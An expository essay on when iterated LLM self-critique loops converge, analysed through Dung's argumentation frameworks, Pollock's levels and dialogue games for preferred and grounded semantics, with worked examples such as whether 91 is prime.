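# When Does Iterated Self-Critique Converge on Sound Conclusions?

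## Self-critique loops and the arguments inside them

In a self-critique loop, a large language model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft, revises it in response, and repeats until some rule stops it. Developers use these loops to polish prose, repair computer code, check reasoning and prepare training data, hoping that an answer revised over several rounds of criticism is more likely to be right than a first attempt. However, the loop may go back and forth without settling, or it may settle on a wrong answer that the model can generate arguments for.

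Self-critique loops date from the early 2020s. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model criticise and rewrite its own responses against a short list of written principles, then trained a model on the rewritten responses. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) generalised the loop into a method that needs no training, only one model and three prompts.

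### The parts of the loop

In Madaan and colleagues' method, the first prompt gives the model a task, and the model writes a draft. The second prompt contains the task and the draft, and asks for feedback that points to particular phrases and proposes a concrete change. In one example, the draft is a program that sums the numbers from 1 to N by adding them one at a time. In its feedback, the model criticizes this as slow and proposes the formula N(N+1)/2, which it then uses in the revised program. The third prompt asks for the revision and includes every earlier draft and criticism, so that the model has a record of its past mistakes. The loop ends after a set number of rounds (at most four in their experiments) or when the feedback contains a stop signal, and the basic algorithm returns the last draft.

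A self-critique loop can stop before its conclusion has stabilized. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of critique and revision on each prompt regardless of what the critiques contained, so the end of the loop did not show whether a fifth round would have changed anything. When the critic decides when to stop, it may stop because the draft has no faults left or because it cannot find the ones that remain. The second case was common on mathematics problems, where ChatGPT's feedback amounted to "everything looks good" 94% of the time and the loop added almost nothing to the score.

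Newer systems often combine several signals to decide when to stop. *DBAutoDoc* (2026) describes a tool that writes documentation for undocumented databases. The tool counts a run as converged when at least two of three conditions hold: the last two rounds made no material change, every confidence score is above a threshold, and a language model classifies the remaining changes as cosmetic. By default, it stops after three rounds even if the run hasn't converged. In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) stop when the expected gain from another round no longer covers its cost.

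Self-critique loops differ most in where the criticism gets its information. Some rely only on the model's own judgement, while others include an outside check, such as a test run, a proof checker, a retrieved document or a human verdict. Hammar and colleagues run each new program against a test suite, score it zero if it fails, and keep the best program so far, so a bad revision can never replace a good one. *WinSyn* (2026) describes a mixed pipeline for building question-answering tests. A language model writes the critique, but a deterministic validator, a program that always returns the same verdict on the same input, decides whether the loop may end. The pipeline also separates the critic from the generator, using different prompts and, where possible, separate model calls, to reduce the risk that a model endorses its own errors.

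A second language model acting as critic is harder to classify. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) counts both critic models and test results as external feedback but treats them separately. That separation matters more than the shared label, because a critic model still offers only an opinion. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) identify circularity as the central difficulty of self-critique, with correction getting worse when the critic shares the generator's blind spots. Two different models can also share blind spots. Outside checks have weaknesses too. A model can receive an accurate error report and attribute the error to the wrong line of code, and many questions have no test to run.

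Researchers have moved towards tying self-critique to external signals. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that almost every new system for refining outputs does this. They rank the signals from formal verifiers, the strongest, down to a model's unaided assessment of itself. Self-critique without an external signal is still worth studying because it isolates what argument can do without new evidence.

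### Three arguments and two attacks

To work out when a loop should settle, we need a description of what happens inside it that ignores the wording. An argument graph, which is a set of arguments with arrows showing which attacks which, provides one. The standard theory comes from Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), which calls such a graph an argumentation framework.

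Suppose someone asks a model whether 91 is a prime number, and the loop produces three arguments.

- **a** (the answer): 91 is prime, because 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it.
- **b** (an objection): 91 is not prime, because 7 × 13 = 91.
- **c** (a reply): the objection fails, because 7 × 13 = 93.

Here b attacks a and c attacks b, and neither attack is returned. Argument a does not attack b because it rests on an incomplete list of divisors and has no force against a correct factorisation. The two attacks also differ in kind. Prakken (2017), in *Argument*, distinguishes attacks on an argument's conclusion, on its premises, and on the step from one to the other; b targets the conclusion of a, and c targets the premise of b. Dung's theory leaves out this internal structure, treating arguments as abstract entities and considering only which arguments attack which.

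That abstraction leaves out whether an argument is correct. In the example, objection b has the arithmetic right and reply c has it wrong, but the graph contains only two arrows. Model-written critiques can also be wrong. When Bai and colleagues inspected critiques from their largest model, they found some reasonable ones but also many that were inaccurate or overstated, although the revisions were still generally less harmful than the originals.

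A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks another member. A set *defends* an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. Five of the eight subsets of {a, b, c} are conflict-free. The other three, {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, b, c}, each contain an internal attack.

| Set | Attackers of its members | Does the set attack them? | Admissible? |
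|---|---|---|---|
| empty set | none | nothing to answer | yes |
| {a} | b | no | no |
| {b} | c | no | no |
| {c} | none | nothing to answer | yes |
| {a, c} | b | yes, through c | yes |

The answer a can be defended only together with c, because a alone does not counter b. Dung's theory defines several kinds of acceptable outcome, called extensions, including grounded, preferred and stable extensions. These differ in how much they accept when arguments conflict, but Prakken shows that for a graph of this shape, all of them accept a and c and reject b.

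Dung linked this theory to solitary reflection by contrasting two ways of reasoning from incomplete information. He compared drawing a plausible conclusion because nothing contradicts it to arguing with Nature, and described reasoning about one's own knowledge or beliefs as "much like arguing with oneself". The second comparison was meant to motivate the theory and isn't evidence about language models, but it fits them well, since the same party makes every argument in a self-critique loop. Dung's guiding principle, the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best", also fits because the loop's stopping rule determines which side has the last word.

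### What it means to converge

Papers on self-critique use "converge" for at least three things, and a loop can converge in one sense while it fails to in another.

Under repeated revision, a text may stop changing. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, treat a round of revision as a function that maps one version of a text to the next. An exact fixed point is a version the function returns unchanged. Because models keep adjusting commas and hyphens long after the substance has stopped changing, they also define an approximate fixed point, reached when less than 2% of the text is edited and the word count changes by less than 3% for two consecutive rounds. They propose this as a practical stopping rule. Their prompt told the model to preserve every claim and number in the text, so the convergence they observed was in the wording.

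The answer may stop changing. *TASR* (2026), which covers systems that search for documents over several rounds, tests for this by checking whether the current answer matches the previous round's, ignoring capitalization, articles, punctuation and extra spaces. An answer therefore counts as stable even if its explanation changes, as it should. But the test compares only two consecutive rounds, so an answer that passes may still change in the next round.

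Neither of these two implies the other. A model can rewrite its whole explanation every round and keep the answer "prime". A text can also pass the approximate test while the answer flips. Inserting the word "not" into a passage of a thousand characters changes about 0.4% of it and barely affects the word count. A loop that alternately inserted and deleted "not" would reverse its answer every round and still pass the test indefinitely.

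The third sense concerns the set of accepted arguments. Take any set S and collect all the arguments that S defends; call the result F(S). If F(S) is S itself, the set is a fixed point: it defends everything it contains and contains everything it defends. Dung proved that the conflict-free sets with this property are exactly his "complete extensions", the positions of a reasoner who believes everything he can defend. One way to find such a set is to begin with nothing and apply F repeatedly, and *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) uses this procedure in its methods for language models. On the example it runs as follows:

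- F(∅) = {c}, because c has no attackers and needs no defence.
- F({c}) = {a, c}, because c attacks the only attacker of a.
- F({a, c}) = {a, c}, and the procedure ends.

These steps only work out the consequences of three existing arguments, so they are not rounds of self-critique, which can introduce new arguments. A self-critique loop could reach the fixed point {a, c} and then, in its next round, replace c with another bad reply to b. The answer would be as stable as before, though the grounds for it would have changed.

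### Acceptable and true

In the example, all three kinds of convergence can occur together. The model repeats its text, the answer stays "prime", and {a, c} is a fixed point. The conclusion that 91 is prime is acceptable given the arguments in the graph, but it is false because 91 is 7 times 13.

Part of this gap comes with any reasoning short of proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines its subject as reasoning that is rationally compelling but not deductively valid, so a good argument can have true premises and a false conclusion. For example, a wall that looks red is probably red, unless the lamp above it is red. People can reasonably draw such a conclusion while accepting the risk that more information will show it is false.

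Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, adds a level between acceptable and true that suits self-critique particularly well, because his subject was a single reasoner that builds up its own arguments over time. A belief is *justified* at a given moment if it survives the arguments the reasoner has produced so far. It is *warranted* if it would survive once all possible relevant reasoning was complete. The conclusion that 91 is prime is justified after c and not warranted, since a little more thought yields a fourth argument:

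- **d** (a further objection): 7 × 13 is 70 + 21, which is 91, so the reply c is wrong.

Adding d to the graph defeats c, which leaves b standing and a without a defence. More rounds of self-critique could therefore correct this error if the model uses them to find d.

Self-critique loops cannot repair every error. Suppose a model has absorbed a wrong date for a treaty and has nothing else in its memory that conflicts with it. No amount of reasoning from that material would correct the date, so the model's belief would remain warranted but false. Tayal and colleagues similarly argue that, in practice, a language model's own feedback cannot identify what is missing when an error comes from a gap in its knowledge. Only an outside check can help with such errors, so it matters whether the model has not yet found the right argument or lacks a necessary fact.

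If a self-critique loop reaches a conclusion that is acceptable given the arguments considered, under what conditions is that conclusion also true?

Dung's theory cannot settle this by itself, partly because its definitions refer to an "arbitrary but fixed" framework, in which the set of arguments doesn't change. A language model generates arguments as it goes, and each new one can overturn the verdict. Maher (2020), in *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation*, describes a game with the same structure as the 91 example. One player puts forward an argument, the opponent defeats it, the first player restores it by defeating the objection, and the opponent defeats it again. The verdict changes at every move, though each verdict is correct for the arguments played so far.

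Logicians noticed the difficulty long before language models made it practical. In *Relating Protocols for Dynamic Dispute with Logics for Defeasible Argumentation*, Prakken (2001) observed that real disputants supply information as they talk, so an outcome holds only relative to a stage of the dispute. He showed that some rules of debate that work on a fixed body of information fail when that information grows. He called a protocol sound if a win for the proponent means that the claim is provable from what the parties have said. A protocol can meet this standard even if what they said was false or left out something decisive.

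Two disputants have at least some incentive to find the decisive argument. In Maher's game the players have opposed aims, so an opponent who holds d has every reason to play it. A model that criticises itself writes for both sides, so it has no opponent who would gain from continuing the search for objections. The model may stop at c in one run and report that 91 is prime, but write d in another and report that it is not. In both runs the accepted arguments are a fixed point of the graph as it stands when the loop stops.

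## Which update rules settle when the arguments are fixed

If the model stops writing new arguments, the graph stays fixed and further rounds only reconsider which arguments to accept. Repeated review often settles under these easy conditions, but some sensible-looking rules for revising the accepted set go back and forth forever. A rule can also settle on whatever the reasoner believed at the start.

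Two rules are enough to show all of this. Each takes a set S of accepted arguments and chooses a new set from the whole graph, so an argument dropped in one round can return in the next. The naive rule, N, keeps every argument that no member of S attacks, so a reviewer who follows it rejects a claim whenever something the reviewer currently accepts counts against it. The defence rule, F, from the previous section, keeps every argument that S defends, so a reviewer who follows it accepts a claim only if the arguments already accepted answer every objection to it.

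N goes back to Pollock's work in the 1980s. Strass (2024), in *What Can Approximation Fixpoint Theory Do For (Abstract) Argumentation?*, calls it Pollock's operator. Young (2020), in *Notes on Abstract Argumentation Theory*, calls it the neutrality function because N picks out the arguments that S is neutral towards.

### Two steps of N make one step of F

Dung proved that applying N twice gives the same result as applying F once. An argument x is in N(N(S)) exactly when none of its attackers is in N(S). An attacker is outside N(S) exactly when S attacks it. So x is in N(N(S)) exactly when S attacks every attacker of x, which is what it means for S to defend x.

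N and F respond differently to a larger starting set. Adding arguments to a set never reduces what it attacks, so N leaves no more arguments standing than before. In symbols, if S ⊆ T (every member of S is also in T), then N(T) ⊆ N(S). F applies N twice, which reverses the inclusion twice and so preserves it. If S ⊆ T, then F(S) ⊆ F(T) (Dung's Lemma 19).

The lemma guarantees that F settles when it starts from the empty set. The empty set is contained in F(∅). Applying F to both sides shows that F(∅) is contained in F(F(∅)), and the same step can be repeated. The accepted set therefore never loses a member, and in a finite graph it must eventually stop gaining them. N has no similar guarantee, because a larger set tends to produce a smaller one at the next step.

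### Three graphs worked by hand

On the graph about whether 91 is prime, where c attacks b and b attacks a, F went from the empty set through {c} to {a, c}. N takes a stranger route to the same place:

∅ → {a, b, c} → {c} → {a, c} → {a, c}

The rule starts from the empty set, which attacks nothing, so it first accepts every argument. It then removes every argument that has an attacker, which leaves c, and finally readmits a because its attacker, b, has been removed. The sets that F produces appear at every second step.

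Next, take two arguments that attack each other. Dung uses a standard example about Richard Nixon: as a Republican he was presumably not a pacifist (a), and as a Quaker he presumably was (b). Starting from the empty set, N gives {a, b}, because neither argument has an accepted attacker. Now both do, so the next step gives the empty set again, and the run keeps alternating between these two sets. If N starts at {a} or {b}, however, it stays there. F never alternates here, and it stays at the empty set, {a} or {b} if it starts there. Under both rules, then, a reasoner who begins with one of the two views keeps it, and repeated review gives no reason to prefer that view to the other.

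The last graph is a three-cycle, which Dung illustrates with a love triangle. Suppose Ann loves Ben, Ben loves Cal and Cal loves Ann, and each argument proposes a couple.

- **a**: Ann and Ben should marry.
- **b**: Cal and Ann should marry.
- **c**: Ben and Cal should marry.

Argument a attacks b because Ann would rather have Ben than Cal. In the same way b attacks c, and c attacks a. Started from {a}, N runs as follows:

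{a} → {a, c} → {c} → {b, c} → {b} → {a, b} → {a}

The sequence returns to its starting set after six steps, with each pair of arguments accepted and then dropped in turn. The three arguments have eight subsets. Six of them lie on this loop, and the other two, the empty set and the full set, alternate with each other. N therefore has no fixed point on this graph.

F can also cycle in the love triangle. Since one step of F is two steps of N, F started from {a} goes to {c}, then {b}, then back to {a}. F is guaranteed to settle only when it starts from the empty set or another admissible set. *On the Graded Acceptability of Arguments in Abstract and Instantiated Argumentation* (2018) proves, for a family of rules of which F is the simplest, that repeated application from an admissible set leads to the smallest fixed point containing that set. The set {a} is not admissible in the love triangle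 because a does not attack its attacker, c.

*Extension-ranking Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2025) proves that a cumulative variant of F, which never drops an argument, stops changing after finitely many steps from any starting set. But in the love triangle, a run that starts from {a} keeps a permanently, even though {a} cannot defend it. A loop built on such a rule would always converge, so its convergence would be no evidence for the opening answer.

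### Grounded, preferred and stable extensions

The places where these rules can come to rest correspond to the three main kinds of extension in Dung's theory.

The *grounded extension* is the smallest fixed point of F, the set reached by applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set. Every finite graph has exactly one. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin describe how to build it with labels in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*. The procedure first labels every unattacked argument "in" and everything those arguments attack "out". It then labels "in" any unlabelled argument whose attackers are all "out", labels that argument's targets "out", and repeats until a pass produces no new labels. Any arguments still unlabelled are undecided. Dung calls the grounded extension sceptical because it contains only what a reasoner cannot avoid accepting.

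A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. Preferred extensions suit a reasoner who wants to accept as much as possible. Every graph has at least one preferred extension, which may be empty, and a graph may have several that contradict each other.

A *stable extension* is a set with no internal attacks that attacks every argument outside it, so it leaves no argument undecided. By Dung's Lemma 14, a set S is a stable extension exactly when it is a fixed point of N, meaning N(S) = S. Every stable extension is also preferred, but some graphs have no stable extension.

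The table adds two larger graphs from Baroni and colleagues to the three above.

| Attacks | Grounded | Preferred | Stable | N from ∅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c attacks b, b attacks a | {a, c} | {a, c} | {a, c} | settles |
| a and b attack each other | ∅ | {a}, {b} | {a}, {b} | alternates |
| a attacks b, b attacks c, c attacks a | ∅ | ∅ | none | alternates |
| a and b attack each other, both attack c, c attacks d | ∅ | {a, d}, {b, d} | {a, d}, {b, d} | alternates |
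| a and b attack each other, b attacks c, and c, d, e form a three-cycle | ∅ | {a}, {b, d} | {b, d} | alternates |

In the four-argument graph, a reasoner who starts from either a or b ends up accepting d, because both a and b defeat c. Two runs of a loop could therefore reach the same conclusion on incompatible grounds. The grounded extension leaves d out because it includes neither a nor b, and so has nothing to defend d against c. Whether that caution is right depends on what the reasoner wants. Someone who only needs to know whether d holds, and is sure that either a or b is correct, has good reason to accept d.

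On the five-argument graph, whether N settles or oscillates depends on the starting belief. From {b} it goes to {b, d, e}, then to {b, d}, where it stays. From {a} it alternates forever between {a} and {a, c, d, e}, because accepting a removes b, the only argument that could break the cycle among c, d and e.

### When N settles, and how fast

On any finite graph, N started from the empty set settles if and only if the grounded extension is stable. The last column of the table follows from this result.

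To prove it, let G be the grounded extension. Two steps of N make one step of F, so the sets at even-numbered steps are ∅, F(∅), F(F(∅)) and so on. These sets grow until they reach G, then stay there. Each odd-numbered step applies N to the set before it, so once the even steps have reached G, every odd step gives N(G). If N(G) = G, the condition for G to be stable, the run has settled. Otherwise it alternates between G and N(G) forever. The proof relies on a chain of inclusions in Dung's Lemma 46, where half of the sets grow towards G from below and the other half shrink towards it from above.

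An alternating run still shows the status of every argument, because N(G) contains G together with the undecided arguments, which G neither includes nor attacks. Over a long enough run, arguments present at every step belong to the grounded extension, those absent at every step are rejected, and those that alternately appear and disappear are undecided. A rule that stops the run at an arbitrary step makes each undecided argument look either accepted or rejected.

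With n arguments, F reaches G in at most (n + 1)/2 steps. Suppose F adds new arguments for k steps. An argument that enters at step 2 or later could not enter earlier, so at least one of its attackers was undefeated until the step before. These attackers are different for each step, and none of them is in G. The graph therefore contains at least k accepted arguments and at least k − 1 rejected ones, so 2k − 1 ≤ n, which gives k ≤ (n + 1)/2. A single chain of attacks with an odd number of arguments meets this bound exactly.

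By this count, four steps of F are enough for any graph of up to eight arguments, and far larger graphs may need only one or two if few of the replies depend on earlier replies. So a cap of four rounds, like the one Madaan and colleagues used, would rarely be the obstacle if each round did the work of one step of F. (There is no particular reason to think that it does.)

On an infinite graph, iterating F may never finish. For example, if an unattacked argument begins an endless chain in which each argument attacks the next, F keeps adding every second argument. Dung showed that the sets still approach the grounded extension in the limit if each argument has only finitely many attackers.

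### Chains, cycles and controversy

Dung's Theorem 30 gives a simple condition on the shape of a graph under which the different kinds of extension agree. If there is no infinite sequence of arguments in which each attacks the one before, the graph has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable. Dung calls such graphs well-founded. An infinite sequence may repeat arguments, so a graph with a cycle is not well-founded, and Young shows that a finite graph is well-founded exactly when it has no cycles.

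For the proof, suppose the grounded extension G is not stable. Then some argument is undecided, meaning that it is not in G and G does not attack it. G does not defend this argument, so G leaves at least one of its attackers unattacked. That attacker is not in G, because G does not attack the original argument. The attacker is therefore also undecided, and the same reasoning applies to it. Repeating the reasoning produces an infinite sequence of attackers, which the assumption rules out.

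On a finite graph without cycles, the starting belief also stops mattering. After one step of N, every unattacked argument is in and stays in. Whether any other argument is in at each step depends only on which of its attackers were in at the previous step, so the verdicts become permanent one layer at a time. On the 91 graph, b is the only argument that ends up out. Starting from {b}, N gives {b, c}, then {c}, then {a, c}. Any lasting influence of a first draft must therefore come from cycles or from something the graph leaves out.

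A cycle of attacks does not always rule out a stable extension. The Nixon example, a cycle of two arguments, has two stable extensions, while the love triangle, a cycle of three, has none. If nothing outside a cycle attacks it, a stable extension must alternate between accepting and rejecting arguments around the cycle, which is possible only when the number of arguments is even.

Dung's Theorem 33 states that if a graph has *limited controversy*, every preferred extension is stable. One argument indirectly attacks another if a path with an odd number of attacks leads from the first to the second, and indirectly defends it if such a path has an even number. An argument that does both is controversial with respect to the other. A graph has limited controversy if it contains no infinite sequence of arguments in which each is controversial with respect to the one before. Since every graph has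 a preferred extension, a graph with limited controversy has at least one stable extension (Corollary 36).

Dung assumes, for contradiction, that some preferred extension is not stable and so leaves some arguments undecided. Limited controversy ensures that at least one of these, A, has nothing controversial with respect to it. He starts with A and adds a smallest set of defenders, then defenders for those, and so on. Every argument in the collection indirectly defends A. If one attacked another, the attacker would also indirectly attack A and would therefore be controversial with respect to A, which the choice of A rules out. The collection is therefore conflict-free and defends itself, so it could be added to the preferred extension, contradicting the assumption that the extension was already as large as possible.

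For finite graphs there is an easier test. Young proves that a finite graph has limited controversy exactly when it has no odd cycle, so a finite graph without odd cycles has a stable extension. The absence of odd cycles isn't necessary, because the five-argument graph has both an odd cycle and a stable extension. It also doesn't guarantee that N settles from the empty set, as the Nixon example shows.

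The second half of Theorem 33 needs the stronger condition that no argument in the graph is controversial. The grounded extension then consists of exactly the arguments that every preferred extension shares. The four-argument graph fails this condition because a both attacks c directly and defends it by attacking b, so d can be in every preferred extension but not in the grounded one.

The shortest odd cycle is a single argument that attacks itself, such as a critique written by a language model which claims that nothing a language model writes deserves belief. On a graph containing only this argument, applying N repeatedly alternates between accepting and rejecting it, and no stable extension exists. A self-attacking argument can also leave other arguments undecided. Young gives a graph in which a attacks both itself and b. Only a attacks a, so no conflict-free set can defend b, and b remains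 undecided because of an objection that no consistent position could include.

Dung argues that a graph can lack a stable extension even when nobody has made a mistake in building it, although he reports that many researchers in logic programming thought otherwise. In the love triangle, the preferences are clear and the attacks are correct, yet no stable arrangement exists. In game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern believed that every cooperative game has a solution of the kind that corresponds to a stable extension, but a later ten-person game, which modelled a meaningful economic system, had none. If Dung is right, a loop that keeps circling may accurately reflect the structure of the problem, and forcing it to end with a definite answer would then make the output worse.

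### Pollock's levels

Pollock defined something very close to a self-critique loop before Dung's theory existed. Prakken and Horty's *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument* quotes his recollection that he developed the idea in 1979 but did not publish it at first: "being ignorant of AI, I did not think anyone would be interested." He published it in 1987.

The definition proceeds in levels. At level 0, every argument is in except those that defeat themselves. At each later level, an argument is in if no argument that was in at the previous level defeats it. An argument is *ultimately undefeated* if it is in at every level from some level onwards.

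Prakken and Horty apply this to a bird called Tweety. The first argument is that Tweety flies, because Tweety is a bird and most birds fly. The second is that Tweety cannot fly, because Tweety is a penguin and most penguins cannot fly. These two attack each other. A third argument attacks only the first, on the ground that a statistic about birds in general does not carry over to penguins. At level 0 all three are in. At level 1 only the third is in, because each of the others was attacked by an argument that was in at level 0. At level 2 the second returns, since its only attacker was out at level 1, and nothing changes after that. The mutual attack is resolved here, unlike in the Nixon case, because the first argument has another attacker that is itself unattacked.

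At each level, Pollock's reasoner re-examines all the arguments using the previous level's verdicts. A defeated argument can be reinstated once the arguments that defeated it are themselves defeated. This seems to be an early form of iterated self-critique, although the reasoner writes no new arguments between levels and starts by accepting almost all of them, whereas a language model starts with one draft.

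Dung saw that moving up a level is the same as applying N. If every argument is in at level 0, the odd-numbered levels are the sets produced by applying F repeatedly to the empty set. He proved that every ultimately undefeated argument belongs to the grounded extension, and that these arguments are the whole extension if each argument has finitely many attackers. *Level n arguments* also classes an argument as ultimately defeated if it is out at every level from some point on, and as provisionally defeated if its status never becomes permanent, as happens with both Nixon arguments.

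Prakken and Horty point out that Dung's equivalence requires that no argument defeats itself. This is because excluding self-defeating arguments at level 0 changes where N starts. Suppose a attacks itself, and a and b attack each other. The grounded extension is empty, but Pollock's levels start from {b}, which N leaves unchanged, so b is ultimately undefeated. That seems the better result, but it depends on b attacking a. In Young's graph, b does not attack a. Level 0 is again {b}, but nothing in it attacks a, so the definition, taken literally, readmits a at level 1. Both arguments are out at level 2, and they alternate between in and out from then on. Pollock (1991) examined self-defeating arguments in detail and worked out how his theory had to change to handle them.

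Pollock later gave up levels. In the version described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Pollock's System*, the reasoner labels arguments "defeated" or "undefeated" under consistency conditions. For example, an argument may count as undefeated only if everything that defeats it counts as defeated. These conditions define acceptable end states but don't specify how a reasoner would reach one. Dauphin, Cramer and van der Torre, in *A Dynamic Approach for Combining Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, instead recover the standard end states as the fixed points of step-by-step updates. For self-critique, the steps matter as much as the end states, since the three-cycle has a fixed point under F, the empty set, that a run starting from {a} never reaches.

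### What a language model's loop would have to supply

All these theorems concern one stage of argument-based inference. Baroni and colleagues divide the process into building the arguments and their attacks from a body of knowledge, choosing which arguments to accept, and drawing the conclusions, and Dung's results cover the second stage. In formal systems, explicit rules also govern the first stage, and Apostolakis, Strass and Wallner extend the fixed-point approach to one such system in *Assumption-based Argumentation Through the Lens of Approximation Fixpoint Theory*. A language model carries out all three stages at once, in prose, and nothing in the loop ensures that its implicit argument graph satisfies the theorems' premises.

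One premise is that the graph stays fixed. The proof that F never drops an argument compares sets within a single graph, so it no longer applies once the critic adds a new argument or attack. The graph must also list every attack. If a model includes the attack from Nixon's party on his pacifism but omits the converse, the graph favors one side of a question that should be undecided, and F will settle on that side with no sign of the error.

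The model must then apply the right rule, and small differences in a prompt could decide which one it applies. An instruction to drop any claim that conflicts with the current answer, and to restore claims once the conflict is gone, describes N. An instruction to keep a claim only if the current answer answers every objection to it describes F. Even with F, the general guarantee requires an admissible starting set, and the loop starts from a draft, which is not admissible if it leaves objections unanswered.

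Both rules update the whole set at once, but models may also reconsider claims one at a time, which changes the outcome for N. In the Nixon example, a model that starts with nothing accepted and reviews the arguments in order accepts the first, since no accepted argument attacks it, and then rejects the second, because the first attacks it. Further review changes nothing. The alternation disappears, but the accepted argument is simply whichever was reviewed first. In the love triangle, one-at-a-time review never settles, because a set that passed every check would have to be a stable extension, and that graph has none.

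## What winning a debate with oneself proves

Self-critique usually starts from one answer, not from a whole graph. The model raises an objection to the answer, replies to it, and repeats this until it has no objections left. Logicians have studied this process as a game between a defender and a questioner. They have shown that, under the rules closest to ordinary self-critique, a win for the defender proves only that the answer belongs to some coherent position, and the opposite answer may also win.

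### The preferred game

In *Preferred Semantics as Socratic Discussion*, Caminada, Dvořák and Vesic model their game on Plato's dialogues, in which Socrates questions people until they contradict themselves.

1. The defender opens by claiming that an argument is "in", meaning accepted.
2. The questioner names an attacker of any argument that the defender has put forward so far. Accepting an argument commits the defender to rejecting all its attackers, so the questioner is in effect asking why this one is "out".
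3. The defender answers with an argument that attacks the one just named.
4. The questioner may not name the same attacker twice, but the defender may repeat an argument.
5. The questioner wins if some argument ends up both in and out. Otherwise, the player who makes the last move wins.

Rule 4 allows one player to repeat answers but bars the other from repeating questions. One argument may defeat several objections, whereas a repeated question already has an answer, and allowing it would let the game run forever.

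In the Nixon example, arguments a (he was not a pacifist) and b (he was) attack each other. The defender claims a. The questioner names b, the only attacker of a, and asks why it is out. The defender answers that a attacks b. The questioner could now only name b again, which rule 4 forbids, so the defender wins in three moves. A defender who starts with b also wins in three moves, with the letters swapped.

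The game does expose incoherent positions. In the love triangle, a attacks b, b attacks c and c attacks a. A defender who claims a has to answer c with b. The questioner then names a, which attacks b, so the defender is committed to a being both in and out.

Caminada states the theorem behind the game in *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion*. If the defender wins even one game for an argument, some preferred extension contains that argument. Conversely, if some preferred extension contains the argument, the defender has a strategy that wins whatever the questioner does.

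The first half holds because the arguments the defender puts forward in a won game form an admissible set. The questioner named every attacker of the set before running out of moves, and the defender answered each one with a member that attacks it. No two members attack each other, because the questioner would have named the attacking one and produced a contradiction. For the second half, the defender picks an admissible set that contains the argument and plays only its members. The defender can answer every attacker from this set, and the questioner cannot repeat a move, so in a finite graph the questioner runs out of moves first.

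A win therefore shows that someone could hold the answer and meet every objection without contradicting themselves. It doesn't show that the answer is in the grounded extension. In the Nixon example, a and b both win, but the grounded extension is empty.

Ho and Schlobach (2025), in *Dialogue-Based Explanations for Logical Reasoning Using Structured Argumentation*, work through a more realistic query. A database records that Victor teaches a graduate course, which under the university's rules makes him a full professor and therefore a researcher. The database also lists him as a teaching assistant on an undergraduate course, and teaching assistants cannot be researchers or lecturers. A defender who claims that Victor is a researcher faces the objection that he is a teaching assistant, replies that he teaches a course and so must be a lecturer, and wins. But a defender of the opposite claim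 also wins. Ho and Schlobach conclude that the system should answer only that Victor is *possibly* a researcher. A self-critique loop that ran just one of the two defences would not reveal that the other could also win.

Losing a game proves even less than winning one. Caminada, Dvořák and Vesic give a graph of six arguments in which the defender wins or loses depending on the choice of reply. A loop that abandons an answer after a failed defence may therefore reject an answer that could have been defended.

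### The grounded game

The defender must win a harder game to show that a reasonable person *has to* accept an argument, not just that they may. Caminada's *A Discussion Game for Grounded Semantics* gives the players four moves.

- "This has to be the case." The defender makes this claim about the opening argument, and later about arguments that attack whatever the questioner has just raised.
- "This can be the case." The questioner says this about an attacker of the defender's latest claim that is still in dispute.
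- "I concede." The questioner grants a claim after retracting all its attackers.
- "I retract." The questioner withdraws an objection after conceding an argument that attacks it.

The questioner must concede or retract as soon as the conditions hold. The defender loses if either player repeats an earlier argument in a "has to be" or "can be" move.

On the graph about 91, the defender says that a has to be the case, the questioner says that b can be, and the defender says that c has to be. Nothing attacks c, so the questioner concedes c, retracts b and concedes a. The defender wins in six moves. In the Nixon example, the defender claims a and the questioner raises b. The defender can only reply with a again, and loses for repeating a claim. A defender who starts with b loses in the same way.

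The ban on repeats ends a circular defence, but the conditions for conceding prevent it from succeeding. The questioner concedes an argument only after retracting all its attackers, and retracts an attacker only after conceding something that attacks it. The first argument conceded must therefore be one that nothing attacks. Later concessions build on earlier ones, much as the defence rule F builds the grounded extension from the empty set. Caminada proves that every argument the questioner concedes, at any stage, belongs to the grounded extension. He also proves that a defender of any argument in the grounded extension can always win by choosing, at each turn, the reply that F adds earliest.

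Caminada and Podlaszewski's *Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue* expresses the ban on circularity differently, in an earlier version of the game. It first shows that without a ban, when two arguments a and b attack each other, the defender can justify accepting a by saying that b is out, justify rejecting b by saying that a is in, and continue like this forever. To stop the defender from begging the question in this way, the paper adds a rule that no reason may contain an open issue, which is a statement the defender has made and the questioner has not yet conceded.

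Caminada later replaced that version, partly because a questioner who took the objections in an awkward order could defeat an argument that belonged to the grounded extension. He also disliked the fact that the defender had to list the objections to his own claims, something he thought people rarely do in natural discussion except by mistake. (Self-critique consists of little else.)

Even winning the grounded game does not prove that a claim is true, since the defender of "91 is prime" has just won it. Caminada accepts this and describes the output of argumentation theory as "what can be defended in rational discussion".

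### Arguing the other side and changing the subject

The ideal game adds a second phase to the preferred game. In the first phase, the defender must win a preferred game for the argument. In the second, the players take the arguments that the defender rejected and try to defend each one in a new preferred game. If any attempt succeeds, another coherent position attacks the defender's, so the defender's position fails. In the Nixon example, a wins the first phase but fails the second because b can also win a preferred game. The ideal game is less strict than the grounded game. In the earlier graph where a attacks itself, and a and b attack each other, b loses the grounded game because it can only answer a by repeating itself, but it passes both phases of the ideal game because nobody can defend a. As Caminada points out, a failed search in the second phase does not prove that no rival position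 exists, since the player defending the rejected argument may have chosen bad replies.

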